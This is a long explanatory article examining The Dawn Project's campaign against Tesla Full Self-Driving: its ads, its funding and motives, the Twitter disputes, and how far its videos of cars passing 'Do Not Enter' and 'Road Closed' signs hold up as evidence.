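# The Dawn Project's videos of Tesla Full Self-Driving passing "Do Not Enter" and "Road Closed" signs

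## Who made the videos, and how did they reach the public?

The Dawn Project is a campaign group in Santa Barbara, California, that wants regulators to ban Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. Dan O'Dowd, who runs a software company in the same city, founded the group in 2021 and funds it. Between 2022 and 2024 it published dozens of videos of Teslas running FSD, in which the cars hit child-sized mannequins, pass stopped school buses and drive past "Do Not Enter" and "Road Closed" signs. O'Dowd paid to reach much of the audience for the group's message, through full-page ads in the New York Times, promoted posts on Twitter and regional ads during two Super Bowls. He still posts such clips, including one from November 2025 that, by his description, shows FSD v14.2.1 trying to drive straight past a "Do Not Enter" sign (O'Dowd, 2025).

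### What Tesla was selling

FSD steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets as well as highways, but it does not make a car autonomous. It is a Level 2 system on SAE International's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, a human driver must watch the road the whole time and, according to Electrek's *The Dawn Project got in trouble with the feds* (2024), remains responsible for everything the vehicle does. So when a Tesla passes a "Do Not Enter" sign while FSD is controlling it, Tesla can answer that the driver should have stopped the car. O'Dowd argues that customers should not have software that needs that much correction.

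Hetzner (2022) reports in *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* that Tesla's lawyers insist on the driver-assistance label, which moves liability for accidents onto paying customers. Business Insider reported in April 2022 that companies such as Waymo, whose cars do not need a driver to monitor them, fall under different rules for reporting accidents and disengagements (when the software hands back control) to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

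O'Dowd's campaign ran during the months when FSD spread beyond employees and enthusiasts. Tesla called the software "Beta" in 2022 and 2023 and "Supervised" from 2024. It first gave the beta to about 1,000 customers in October 2020, and a year later opened it to owners who scored well on the company's own measure of safe driving. About 60,000 cars had it in February 2022, and more than 100,000 by that August. Late in 2022, Tesla offered it to any buyer in North America who requested it from the car's screen. Hetzner (2023) reported in *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech* that some 400,000 cars in the United States and Canada had FSD Beta by February 2023. The price rose from $10,000 at the start of 2022 to $12,000 and then $15,000.

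### O'Dowd's business and the charge of self-interest

O'Dowd founded Green Hills Software in 1982, according to TechFinitive's *Meet Dan O’Dowd, Elon Musk’s least favourite billionaire*. The company builds operating systems and programming tools for embedded systems, the computers inside other machines. Its work has gone into Boeing's 787, the F-35 fighter and NASA's Orion spacecraft. The Dawn Project describes him on its website as the world's leading expert in software that never fails and cannot be hacked. The group says it wants all software in safety-critical infrastructure to meet that standard, and it lists FSD as the first danger.

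Critics pointed to O'Dowd's business interests as soon as the first advertisement ran, in January 2022. His company, Green Hills, supplies the BMW iX, an electric rival to Tesla's Model X, and he had not mentioned this when he announced the ad. Mihalascu (2022), in *NYT Ad Claims FSD Beta Would Kill Millions*, considered this enough by itself to discredit the ad's claims. Fox Business reported in *Elon Musk 'trash'-talks software CEO's Full Self-Driving slam* that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called Green Hills' software "a pile of trash" and agreed with a comment that critics of FSD "always have a huge financial interest in a competing solution". Tesla's supporters said General Motors and Ford were also Green Hills customers.

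O'Dowd's replies do not sit easily together. He told Fox Business that a product's competitors are the best source of information about it, because they take it apart and find out what it does wrong, whereas "the salesman is never going to tell you those things." Three months later he told Business Insider that Green Hills does not make self-driving software and has no financial interest in FSD. The January answer more or less accepts the label of competitor; the April answer rejects it. (He also told Fox Business that Tesla built the original version of Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, with Green Hills software, and that he had backed away from the project because he doubted it would work. Fox Business could not confirm this.)

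CBS News' *One Super Bowl ad accused Tesla of putting children at risk* states that Green Hills has developed its own self-driving software and is a direct competitor. In a November 2022 press release, The Dawn Project (2022) described the business more narrowly, writing that Green Hills offers car companies operating systems and development tools, including for the safety and security of "production-level automated driving systems". If that is right, Green Hills sells components to Tesla's competitors but does not itself sell a rival to FSD. O'Dowd's denial that it competes with Tesla would then be true only in a narrow sense, since he stands to gain when those customers do well. This interest is a good reason to examine which drives he chose to film and how he described them, but it is not evidence of whether a given car passed a given sign. Electrek, which otherwise harshly criticizes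 O'Dowd, similarly says that benefiting from the publicity does not by itself make him wrong.

### Newspaper pages, a Senate race and a rejected tweet

The first full-page ad ran in the New York Times on Sunday 16 January 2022 under the title "Don't be a Tesla crash test dummy". In it, O'Dowd claimed that millions of people would die every day if the version of FSD available then had full control of every vehicle. He based this on a study of clips that Tesla owners had posted online, in which he counted a "critical driving error" every eight minutes and an error likely to cause a collision every 36 minutes. He offered $10,000 to anyone who could name another commercial product from a Fortune 500 company that malfunctions as often. Mihalascu objected that O'Dowd had gone through other people's videos when he could have tested the software himself. The group later carried out its own drives.

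In April O'Dowd entered the race for a US Senate seat in California, with FSD as his only issue and a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign. He said he wanted politicians to see an issue "that gets votes". Business Insider raised another possible motive, that candidates have stronger free-speech protection, and reported that he had promised to drop out if FSD came off the road for an extended period. He finished tenth in the June primary with 74,916 votes, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla closely.

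In August, the Dawn Project ran a television campaign based on a test in which a Tesla drove towards a child-sized mannequin. The video had about a million views by the end of the month, and Tesla sent a cease-and-desist letter over it. O'Dowd had expected hostility and made it part of his plan. In Pacific Coast Business Times' *O’Dowd’s fight against Tesla, Musk continues* that December, he said that few people dared to contradict Musk in public and that he meant to show someone could take the abuse and carry on. He thought FSD might then disappear, either because buyers lost interest once they saw how badly it drove or because the government stepped in.

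Two more full-page ads followed in the New York Times in November 2022, a week apart. The first was about children. It cited mannequin tests of FSD Beta 10.69.2.2, demanded that Tesla disable the software immediately, and suggested that the company's staff and directors could one day face liability for manslaughter. Carscoops (2022) and O'Dowd's post both date this ad to 6 November, though the group's press release implies 8 November. The second ad was about FSD at "Do Not Enter" and "Road Closed" signs. O'Dowd posted about it on 13 November and claimed that 89% wanted the software banned.

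The week before, O'Dowd's figure had been 93%, and in the Super Bowl ad three months later it was 90%. *The dishonesty of The Dawn Project's anti-Tesla Super Bowl ad*, a blog post by a Tesla owner who agreed that FSD was too unreliable to trust, points out that the 90% means nothing unless we know who was surveyed and how the question was worded. The same is true of the 89%, which is evidence of little except how O'Dowd wanted the public to see the issue.

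The child-mannequin ad led to the first clash with Twitter, which Musk had bought only weeks earlier. O'Dowd tried to pay to promote a tweet with a picture of the ad. Twitter refused, saying the tweet broke its ban on promoting political content. The company's stated reason for the ban was that political messages should earn their reach rather than buy it. ForkLog's *Twitter rejected a promotional post criticizing Tesla’s Full Self-Driving* relays these details from The Verge. The tweet stayed up. O'Dowd said the refusal "raises serious questions" about Musk's commitment to free speech.

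He had some reason to be suspicious, because he had advertised on Twitter before Musk owned it. But applying the rule to the tweet was not absurd. The tweet cited 93% support for a ban and tagged both the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, and California's motor vehicle department. Gizmodo sensibly distinguished between a call to make FSD illegal, which would presumably count as political under Twitter's policy, and a video of the software failing to detect a child, which it would be a stretch to call political.

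### The Super Bowl ad of February 2023

The sign footage reached its largest audience on 12 February 2023, in a 30-second commercial during Super Bowl LVII. The commercial showed a Tesla driving past "Do Not Enter" and "Road Closed" signs, along with mannequins, strollers and a stopped school bus, while a narrator blamed Tesla's "deceptive marketing" and "woefully inept engineering". TechCrunch quotes the voiceover's list, which begins with a child in a school crosswalk and mentions ignored "Do Not Enter" signs near the end.

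The ad cost $598,000, a Dawn Project spokesperson confirmed to CBS News. A figure of $6 million to $7 million also circulated, but that was the reported price of 30 seconds in the national broadcast. Los Angeles Times' *California billionaire ramps up attack on Elon Musk’s Tesla* quoted it without giving the sum O'Dowd had paid. Local stations get a share of the advertising time in a network broadcast and sell it to advertisers, such as car dealers and roofers, who want to reach a single city. O'Dowd bought this local time at a tenth of the national rate or less.

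He said he chose Washington, DC, and the state capitals Austin, Tallahassee, Albany, Atlanta and Sacramento so that politicians and regulators would see the ad. (The Los Angeles Times lists New York instead of Albany.) The group called on NHTSA and the Department of Motor Vehicles to switch FSD off until Tesla had fixed the defects. The campaign also included full-page ads in Politico and more television time in Washington. Because it wanted a regulator to act, spending a few hundred thousand dollars in those cities was probably better value than advertising nationwide at ten times the price.

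Tesla, which had closed its press office in 2020, did not formally reply. Musk wrote on Twitter that the ad would "greatly increase public awareness that a Tesla can drive itself ...", and he replied with a laughing emoji to a tweet that called the group's testing fake. When Tesla agreed to recall FSD Beta a few days later, O'Dowd said "we have achieved our goal", although, as Hetzner noted, NHTSA's investigation had been open since August 2021, before the Dawn Project bought its first page of advertising.

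### Twitter's ban of July 2023

The second clash with Twitter went further than the first because it affected O'Dowd's whole account. On 10 July 2023 The Dawn Project (2023) announced that he could no longer advertise there. The group says the trouble began with a live-streamed drive in June. Ross Gerber, a prominent Tesla investor, had challenged O'Dowd to try FSD in Gerber's own car, and the car went through a stop sign at 35 mph before Gerber braked. The group says a tweet of the incident drew more than 25 million views. It then promoted a video of a Tesla on FSD hitting child and Labrador mannequins. Twitter approved the video, but on 7 July, a couple of hours into the promotion, it barred the account from advertising.

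The notice that O'Dowd published gave only "a policy violation by one or more users" as the reason, and Twitter did not respond when Bloomberg Law asked about it, according to *Tesla Critic Says He’s Been Banned From Advertising on Twitter* (2023). The ban on political content is a less obvious explanation this time, because Musk had announced plans in January to allow all kinds of political advertising, as Associated Press' *Elon Musk plans to open Twitter’s gates* (2023) reported. O'Dowd says Musk silenced him because the tests were starting to persuade people. The timing fits that explanation, but it comes only from O'Dowd's side, and nobody outside Twitter knows which policy the company meant.

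The connection with road signs is weaker than the group's announcement suggests. The announcement lists ignored "Do Not Enter" signs among the subjects of the promoted videos, but the tweets it then describes and connects to the ban show the stop sign and the mannequins.

### The boycott ads of 2024

With FSD still on the road a year after his first Super Bowl ad, O'Dowd ran two commercials during Super Bowl LVIII, on 11 February 2024, this time asking viewers to boycott Tesla. He said the only thing that would move the company was "to deny them your money". He spent $552,000, a little less than before, for twice the airtime in fewer and smaller markets. Rothenberg's *Tech CEO calls for Tesla boycott over self-driving capabilities* lists Washington again, along with Santa Barbara, Dover in President Joe Biden's home state of Delaware, and Traverse City, Michigan, near the home of Transportation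 Secretary Pete Buttigieg, so politicians were still part of the intended audience. O'Dowd had also budgeted for Sacramento, but the CBS station there turned him down, saying it does not accept advocacy ads on social causes. School Transportation News' *Super Bowl Ad Slams Tesla’s Full-Self Driving Mode Used Around School Buses* gives a different list of places, which looks like the previous year's without New York.

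Press accounts of these commercials mention crashes, school buses and mannequins, but no longer mention "Do Not Enter" signs. One of the two ads dealt with Autopilot and used footage of real collisions. The other referred to a North Carolina teenager whom a Tesla struck as he left a school bus in March 2023. KTVU's *California tech leader targets Elon Musk, calls for boycott of Tesla* reported that when O'Dowd posted the ads on X, formerly Twitter, a disclaimer appeared with them saying the driver had been steering manually. School Transportation News wrote that FSD had been on, while Electrek wrote that the investigation was still open and nobody yet knew. An ad that presented the case as a failure of self-driving software therefore went beyond the available evidence.

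The Autopilot ad showed the official seal of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, in the corner of its crash footage. The next day, NTSB (2024) stated publicly that it had played no part in the ad, had not authorised the use of its seal and did not endorse the Dawn Project's work. In a letter to the group, which Electrek printed, the agency called the use unlawful because federal rules require its prior written approval. It demanded that the group remove the seal from its website, its YouTube page and any further broadcasts. The Dawn Project soon covered the seal with a large blur that stays on screen for about half of the video. The NTSB objected only to the seal and the endorsement it implied, and did not dispute the ad's claims about Tesla. Its statement directed readers to the agency's own investigations of crashes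 involving Level 2 cars.

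## What did the videos show Tesla cars doing at signs and closures?

### Owners' clips and the eight-minute figure

The Dawn Project started with videos that Tesla owners had posted on YouTube. Before its first newspaper ad, the group downloaded 21 of them, a little over seven hours of driving, and graded the driving by the rules of the California driving test. It reported the results in *Tesla Full Self-Driving Safety Analysis* (2022), dated 3 January. The official test usually lasts 20 minutes, and a learner passes with no critical errors and no more than 15 minor ones, such as a jerky turn or a missing signal. Critical errors include disobeying a traffic sign or signal, hitting something avoidable, and forcing another driver to take evasive action.

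The figure of one critical error every eight minutes refers to version 10 of FSD Beta, which Tesla released in September 2021. The grader counted 34 critical errors in 4 hours and 51 minutes of it, or one every 8 minutes and 34 seconds. Version 8, about nine months older, had made one every 4 minutes and 8 seconds. The group published its counts video by video, which makes it possible to break version 10 down further:

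| FSD Beta version | Videos | Footage | Critical errors | Average time between them | Likely collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 6 | 2 h 16 min | 33 | 4 min 8 s | 9 |
| 10.0 | 2 | 40 min | 2 | 20 min | 0 |
| 10.2 | 9 | 3 h 20 min | 29 | 6 min 55 s | 8 |
| 10.3 and 10.3.1 | 4 | 51 min | 3 | 17 min | 0 |

A "likely collision" is one the grader judged would almost certainly have happened if the driver had not stepped in. Release 10.2 accounts for all eight likely collisions in version 10 and 29 of its 34 critical errors. The four videos of newer releases look better, but they total only 51 minutes, and the group graded just two of the 18 videos it had found of 10.3.1, which is too little to show that Tesla had fixed much. Still, the eight-minute figure mostly describes one release from October 2021, which Tesla had already replaced when the ad ran in January.

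The figure also isn't specific to road signs, because the study gives one total of critical errors for each video and does not separate missed signs from bad turns or near misses. The group acknowledged that the person who graded the videos was not a trained driving instructor. The ad's wording, "a critical malfunction every eight minutes", as quoted by Leow (2022) in *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Mode Disparaged In Wild, Full-Page New York Times Ad*, was also stronger than the study's. A critical error fails a learner driver but need not put anyone in danger, whereas "malfunction" suggests something closer to a breakdown.

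Mihalascu accused the group of cherry-picking. As a criticism of the study, this seems too harsh. The group says it avoided videos with strongly positive or negative titles and drew on as many channels as it could, and six of the 21 videos contain no critical error at all. Someone hunting for failures would hardly have kept those. (Owners choose what to upload in the first place, of course, and that could bias the sample in either direction.)

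The charge fits the April 2022 television ad, "Unsafe at Any Speed", much better. According to Electrek's *Tesla attacked in multi-million-dollar national ad campaign*, the campaign compiled the ad from clips of much longer drives that owners had posted. InsideEVs' *Billionaire Rival Attacks Tesla In Pricey Ad Campaign* reports objections from Tesla's fans, owners and investors, who said that the clips were old and lacked context, and that O'Dowd had not asked permission from the people who made them, some of whom appear on camera.

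Permission has no bearing on how the cars drove, but the software version does. The error rate in The Dawn Project's own study halved between versions 8 and 10, so viewers needed to know which version the car was running. The study reported how many hours of driving its errors came from, but a clip with the uneventful parts of the drive cut out shows only that FSD made that mistake once.

### The sign footage of November 2022 and the Super Bowl ad

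By the autumn of 2022 the group was filming its own drives. The sign tests behind its second New York Times ad, that November, are much less well documented than the mannequin tests behind the first. The Dawn Project said it ran the mannequin tests in October on a public road in Goleta, next to Santa Barbara, using FSD Beta 10.69.2.2, and gave the speeds and the number of runs. No comparable account gives the date, place, driver or number of attempts for the sign drives. They probably used 10.69.2.2 or a version close to it, since the group had been testing that version a few weeks earlier, but this is only an inference from the dates.

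That December, O'Dowd told Pacific Coast Business Times that FSD had taken him the wrong way down a one-way street "multiple times" in recent months. This may well be the same mistake, since "Do Not Enter" signs commonly stand at the exit of a one-way street, but he did not say which street it was or whether it had a sign.

The 2023 Super Bowl ad showed both kinds of sign, but its narration, as quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla Critics Put A Harsh Spotlight On FSD* (2023), mentioned "Do Not Enter" signs but not closed roads. InsideEVs' *Dan O'Dowd Pays For Super Bowl Ad Directed Against Tesla's FSD Beta* lists "entering a closed street" among the clips.

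The ad shows at least seven failures in 30 seconds, so each gets only a few seconds. SlashGear describes footage shot over the driver's shoulder. Viewers cannot tell from such short clips how the car approached the sign or what the driver did afterwards. They also cannot tell how many times the group tried before the car failed, which a Tesla owner complained about in *The dishonesty of The Dawn Project’s anti-Tesla Super Bowl ad*.

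It is also unclear where the group filmed the sign clips. The group said it ran its tests on public roads, according to Autoblog (2023). The Santa Barbara Independent, a local newspaper, later reported that the ad was filmed on a private stretch at the top of Glen Annie Road. Both can be right if the group used several places, in which case the sign clips could come from either kind of road.

### Eight passes behind Peabody Charter School

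The best evidence about signs comes from a test the group held in front of outsiders. On Thursday 22 June 2023, behind Peabody Charter School in the San Roque neighbourhood of Santa Barbara, O'Dowd's team set out to re-create the school bus scene from the Super Bowl ad, using a bus and driver hired from Riverside. About 15 people came with O'Dowd, including his two sons, publicists from a London firm and the makers of the YouTube channel AI Addict. The crew fixed GoPros and phones to the car, and neighbours came out to watch.

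A reporter from the Santa Barbara Independent was also there as the AI Addict group, with O'Dowd on board, drove repeatedly around the school. On each lap, the reporter writes, the Tesla stopped at the stop sign on the corner, then drove past the "Do Not Enter" and "Road Closed" signs on Calle Rosales and past the bus, which had its stop sign extended and blinking. The car passed the bus eight times without stopping. Other drivers who came down Calle Rosales during the test stopped for the bus.

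The software was probably FSD Beta 11.4.4 or 11.3.6. The newspaper does not give the version, but The Dawn Project (2023) said in a press release that it tested both that June. The people in the car were not neutral. Tesla had fired John Bernal, who created AI Addict, after he posted videos of its software making mistakes.

This is still far stronger evidence than the advertisement, because someone from outside the group counted eight failures in eight attempts, whereas the ad shows one failure out of an unknown number. The Autopian's *Tesla Using Full Self-Driving Beta Runs A Stop Sign* partly confirms the result. It reports that the group's livestream that day showed FSD passing a school bus's stop sign and a road closure sign with a different driver at the wheel than earlier. How much eight laps of one street can prove about FSD in general and whether the set-up was fair are separate questions.

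O'Dowd told the reporter that the car probably misidentifies the bus as an ordinary truck with its hazard lights flashing. The article does not quote him explaining why the car drove past the two road signs.

### The stop sign on the Gerber drive

The earlier driver was Ross Gerber, a Tesla investor. His drive is useful because a defender of FSD controlled much of it. He was at the wheel of his own car and, according to The Dawn Project, chose the route to show what version 11.4.4 could do. The group recorded the drive with 19 cameras, some of which filmed the car's display.

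The Autopian reviewed the key seconds frame by frame. Very close to the stop sign, the car is going 36 mph, and the display shows the planned path in blue, which means FSD is active. The display also seems to show a stop sign. The car enters the intersection at about 35 mph with traffic crossing ahead. Gerber brakes hard, the path turns grey as FSD disengages, and the car stops just short of a white Audi SUV, whose driver honks.

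Gerber said afterwards that he had taken control ten feet before the sign, and that FSD was off before the car met any other vehicle. But at 35 mph a car covers ten feet in a fifth of a second and needs something like 60 feet to stop even under hard braking, so a car still at that speed ten feet from the sign was going to run it. One Tesla supporter pointed out that the stop line lies a little beyond the sign, others said the sign was hidden, and some accused Gerber of pressing the accelerator himself. The Autopian rejected all of these explanations and noted that a "stop ahead" sign had given advance warning. It says FSD handled plenty of situations well on the rest of the drive, though Gerber had to take over at other times too.

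O'Dowd concluded that FSD "sometimes does not register basic safety critical road signs". But if the stop sign did appear on the display, some part of the system had registered it, and the car drove on anyway.

### What it takes to obey a closure sign

If a car's navigation route runs down a street that a road crew closed that morning, its cameras must detect the closure sign early enough for the car to react. At 25 mph, the car travels about 37 feet per second, so it has very little time if a parked van hides the sign until the last moment.

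The software must also classify the sign correctly. Stop signs and "Do Not Enter" signs are both red and white, but a driver may continue after stopping at a stop sign and may not pass a "Do Not Enter" sign. The wording on closure signs also matters, because residents may still use a street closed only to through traffic.

The software then has to work out which street or lane the sign applies to, and whether the car's planned path enters it. For example, a "Do Not Enter" sign at the mouth of a side street does not apply to a car going straight on.

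If the path does enter it, the car must abandon that path, even though the map shows the street as open. It can stop and leave the decision to the driver, or it can look for a detour. For a detour, the navigation system has to treat the street as closed from then on, or it will keep sending the car back to the same barrier. (Tesla need not have written a separate piece of software for each of these steps, but a car that obeys the sign has to manage all of them.)

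Electrek's *My Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta 10.69 first drive was a fail* (2022) describes a reporter's drive through Shawinigan, Quebec, in September 2022 with FSD version 10.69.2. FSD did not seem to see a barrier that stuck out into his lane. It asked him to take over less than a second before reaching the barrier, then got around it anyway. Within a few minutes, he came to a blocked road. This time FSD appeared to detect the barrier, but it began to steer around it into the closed street until he braked. He thought a system with navigation should have been able to find a detour.

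Toni Ezero, an owner who tested the same version in Detroit, suspected the map was at fault. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Beta 10.69.2 Hits Downtown Detroit* reports that he called Tesla's progress "huge" but urged the company to rely on vision instead of maps for temporary construction and "Do Not Enter" signs. This is one owner's guess, but it would explain why a car detects a closure and still drives into it.

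A bystander cannot tell whether the cameras missed the sign, the software misread it, or the planner prioritized the map, because the car drives past in each case. Footage of the car's display can help narrow down the cause, as it did on the Gerber drive, but may not establish it. The Autopian once asked an engineer about a video in which a Tesla on FSD made a dangerous move as a tram approached. The engineer, who had tested such systems for a major carmaker, was sure the car had detected the tram and its speed, but said, "I can't tell why it decided to do this."

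The Peabody test leaves the same uncertainty. The car stopped at the stop sign on the corner all eight times and drove past the two signs around the bend all eight times. FSD relying more on its map than its cameras would explain this, because a map can include permanent stop signs, while a "Road Closed" sign usually goes up for a few days. But the results would also make sense if Tesla had trained the software thoroughly on stop signs, which are everywhere, and hardly at all on closure signs. Tesla could fix the second problem with more training examples, but fixing the first would require letting a sign override the map.

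## Was the software engaged, and were the tests fair?

The analysis so far assumes that FSD was driving. A clip filmed with FSD switched off would reveal nothing about the software, and since August 2022 Tesla's supporters have accused O'Dowd's team of faking its tests in roughly this way. They also argue that the tests would be unfair even with FSD on, a separate complaint that needs its own evidence.

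### The Willow Springs test

The dispute over whether the software was engaged began with mannequin tests, months before the first ad about road signs. On 21 June 2022 a professional driver took a Tesla to Willow Springs International Raceway in Rosamond, California, as Hope reported in *Video Shows Tesla’s Self-Driving Tech Puts Children in Danger* (2022). The car was a Model 3 with FSD Beta 10.12.2. By the Dawn Project's account, the crew marked a 120-yard lane with cones and stood a child-sized mannequin at the end. The driver, Art Haynie, reached 40 mph, engaged FSD as he entered the lane, and then touched neither the wheel nor the pedals. The group reported three runs, with impacts at 24 to 27 mph, though O'Dowd later told Pacific Coast Business Times that there had been four. The group put the footage into a national television ad on 9 August.

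A day later, Electrek's *Tesla self-driving smear campaign releases ‘test’* argued that Haynie had never managed to switch FSD on. In the ad he presses the stalk that should engage it, but the line on the display that marks the car's planned path stays grey, and no steering-wheel icon appears at the top left. Electrek thought this was probably because FSD relies on map data and the raceway is a closed course. The impact speeds also seemed consistent with FSD being off, since a Tesla slows down by itself when nobody is pressing the accelerator.

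The group answered with a sworn statement from Haynie, quoted by Hetzner, that he had activated FSD "in the manner instructed by the owner's manual". This is weak evidence, because a driver can follow the manual and fail to notice that the system has not started. An exhibit with the statement showed an FSD warning on the car's screen, but Electrek recognised it as the notice that owners accept in the settings menu, so it proves only that the car had the software.

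The group then released more footage from inside the car, which was much better evidence. Stumpf (2022), in *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin*, wrote that the display now appeared to show FSD engaged. WhichCar, an Australian motoring site, considered this verified. Even Drive Tesla Canada, a news site for Tesla enthusiasts, reported in a headline that the raw footage showed FSD was active, "but there's more to the story". Electrek conceded in an update that the new footage showed FSD on. This contradicts Electrek's earlier explanation about maps, since the software could evidently start at the raceway.

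But Electrek did not withdraw the accusation. In the first run of the new footage, the car alerts the driver to take over well before the impact and hits the mannequin at under 20 mph, which matches none of the three speeds the group had published. In a follow-up, *Tesla sends cease and desist to billionaire running smear campaign* (2022), Electrek also pointed out that the group had footage with FSD active and had left it out of the ad. Electrek says O'Dowd refused to answer its questions about the discrepancies and claimed on Twitter that Electrek had "fabricated" the story.

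Other critics suspected that the driver was pressing the accelerator. If a driver does this while FSD is on, the car warns that it will not brake. Tesmanian, another site friendly to Tesla, complained that the supposedly raw video was a montage and that the camera operator had left out the lower part of the screen, where warnings appear. One owner thought a blurred message in one clip looked like the accelerator warning. Two weeks later, in *Tesla sends cease and desist letter to Dan O'Dowd*, Drive Tesla Canada still said that someone seemed to have manipulated the test and that the blurring made it more suspicious.

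O'Dowd told CNN that the blurred messages were about uneven tyre wear and unavailable supercharging. McFarland reports in *People are now testing Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ on real kids* that CNN could not check this because O'Dowd provided no sharper video. That August, O'Dowd published a second test in which the car hit the mannequin again. It was filmed on a residential street, with the accelerator pedal in view and without the cones, which some owners said had discouraged the car from steering around the mannequin.

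FSD was probably on during at least some of the Willow Springs runs, but it appears to be off in one shot in the ad. The Dawn Project also overstated its result. It said the test had "conclusively demonstrated" that FSD does not avoid a child or even slow down, but by its own figures the car slowed by about 15 mph before each impact. If FSD slowed the car, the claim is wrong unless FSD was slowing for something other than the mannequin, and if the car was just coasting, FSD was off.

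### Tesla's letter and O'Dowd's answer

Tesla's deputy general counsel, Dinna Eskin, wrote to O'Dowd on 11 August, calling the group's testing "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent" (Tesla, *Cease and Desist*, 2022). She demanded that the group stop the ads, take down the test-track videos, publish a retraction within 24 hours, disclose who had paid for the tests, and name any regulators that had endorsed its methods. She also told the group to preserve its documents and reserved the right to take legal action.

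Eskin took her evidence about engagement from Electrek but stated it more carefully. Electrek claimed in its headline that FSD was "never engaged", while she wrote that it was not engaged "at times". She offered no data from the car. The Washington Post revealed the letter in a story that IOL reprinted as *Tesla demands removal of video of cars hitting child-size mannequins*, and noted there that parts of Electrek's report had since come into question.

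Eskin also cited crash-prevention tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which a 2022 Model 3 and a Model Y avoided child dummies. Those tests evaluated automatic emergency braking, which she described as standard on every Tesla. But if every Tesla brakes for children by itself, FSD being off does not explain why this one hit a mannequin. Either the emergency braking failed to detect the mannequin or acted too late, or something overrode it, such as a foot on the accelerator.

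O'Dowd refused to comply. McFarland reports in *Tesla ‘full self-driving’ debate escalates with legal threats, banned videos* that O'Dowd published a 1,736-word reply and that a spokesperson said the group would spend another $2 million promoting the video. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, O'Dowd wrote that Musk was "obsessed with stopping me" from showing that FSD could hit a child in a school crosswalk.

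Tesla does not seem to have followed up on the letter. O'Dowd said that December that nothing had happened since, and a critic who brought up the letter on Twitter the next March mentioned no lawsuit. This does not vindicate the tests, because Tesla may have preferred to avoid a trial in which O'Dowd's lawyers could ask for its internal data on FSD.

### Owners test their own cars

Tesla owners tried to refute the video with their own tests. Carmine Cupani, in North Carolina, had his 11-year-old son stand in a parking lot while his car approached on FSD at 35 mph. The car stopped well short of the boy. Tad Park tested his car with two of his own children, starting from a standstill, and it stopped every time. He was not comfortable repeating O'Dowd's 40 mph approach. NHTSA told the public not to use children in such tests, and YouTube removed at least three of the videos.

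Jon Herrity, an automation engineer, tested his Model 3 for three days with three mannequins. He made the first from his daughter's clothes, newspaper and a balloon. In his video, the car is extremely cautious around people. Loveday (2022), in *Tesla FSD Beta Tester Parodies Dan O'Dowd*, thought the video worked as a rebuttal but admitted having no way to know whether O'Dowd's ad was legitimate.

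Franklin Cadamuro, a Tesla fan in Toronto, tested his car with a figure he had built from Amazon boxes. The car slowed as it approached, then sped up and hit the boxes. He suspected that the cameras lost sight of them once they were right in front of the bumper. In other runs at higher speeds, the car steered around them.

O'Dowd had claimed that Teslas on FSD "will indiscriminately mow down children". The owners' tests refute that as a general rule, but they can't show that his footage was false. Cadamuro's collision makes the footage easier to believe, because Cadamuro had no wish to make FSD look bad. Owners, like O'Dowd, choose which runs to publish. None of these tests involved a road sign.

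### Does the doubt extend to the sign clips?

Eskin's letter does not mention road signs, and some objections to the Willow Springs test don't apply to the sign videos. For example, missing map data is a poor reason to think FSD was off on an ordinary city street such as Calle Rosales.

Other doubts matter more for the sign tests than for the mannequin tests. Emergency braking reacts to obstacles, not to "Do Not Enter" signs, so a driver could fake a sign test just by leaving FSD off and driving on. Pressing the accelerator with FSD on would be just as hard to spot. A video can rule out both only if it shows the display, the pedals and the sign in one continuous shot, which the brief over-the-shoulder clips in the Super Bowl ad are unlikely to do. The group had already used a shot with FSD apparently off in one ad, so it is reasonable to want evidence beyond its word for the next.

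The evidence is better for the test behind Peabody Charter School, but still incomplete. The Santa Barbara Independent counted eight failures, but it describes the car's route and behaviour, not its display, so it does not independently confirm that FSD was on. We depend on the people in the car and the livestream for that. If FSD was off, the people in the car would have had to fake its use for eight laps while the cameras ran, which seems unlikely.

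O'Dowd offered the Gerber drive as his answer to the accusation of fakery, saying in a Dawn Project press release that he had accepted Gerber's challenge "to demonstrate that our tests are genuine". The drive shows that FSD could run a stop sign with a Tesla investor at the wheel, which makes the other sign failures more plausible. But it can't prove that the clips the group had filmed months earlier were genuine.

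Critics also used Twitter's community notes, which let users propose corrections to tweets. The site shows a note to everyone only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A December 2022 note claimed that Electrek had "debunked" the mannequin test, four months after Electrek conceded that FSD was active in the additional footage (Birdwatch Archive, 2022). A May 2023 note repeats most of the earlier one, including its figure of 55 million miles without a reported injury (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). In March 2023, according to Birdwatch Archive, another user accused O'Dowd of manipulating the software "by various means beyond normal operation" but did not name any of them.

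One note concerned a stop sign. Birdwatch Archive dates it to 24 June 2023, two days after the Gerber drive, and its writer says the driver had disabled FSD before the sign. This is probably Gerber's own defence, which the car's speed near the sign undermines. The archive lists all three 2023 notes as needing more ratings.

None of these notes mentions a "Do Not Enter" or "Road Closed" sign. Their arguments are about mannequins, a stop sign and O'Dowd himself, though one of the notes may have been a response to a sign clip, since the archive does not reproduce the tweets. The lack of a specific challenge is weak evidence in favor of the sign clips, because a video of a car hitting a child-sized figure was always going to attract more scrutiny than one of a car entering a closed street.

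### Who closed Calle Rosales?

Even if FSD was on for all eight laps at Peabody, the test might have been unfair. The Santa Barbara Independent does not report who put up the two signs or whether the street was officially closed. O'Dowd's crew most likely put them up, since it included about six people in orange safety T-shirts and the Super Bowl ad it was re-creating shows the same two kinds of sign. The crew may also have had permission to close the street, in which case the signs were valid even though they were staged.

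A borrowed sign looks the same on camera as an official one, so the car should obey both. The placement could matter, however, because road crews often put a barrier across the lane they are closing. If O'Dowd's team stood its signs at the kerb and left the lane open, the car had fewer cues that the road was closed than it would at many real closures.

The motorists who stopped for the bus that day offer a rough human comparison, and Johnetta Lane, the bus driver, said that most people do stop when she extends the stop sign. The newspaper doesn't report which direction those motorists came from, so they may have driven past the road signs, as the Tesla did, or come from the other end of the street and never seen them.

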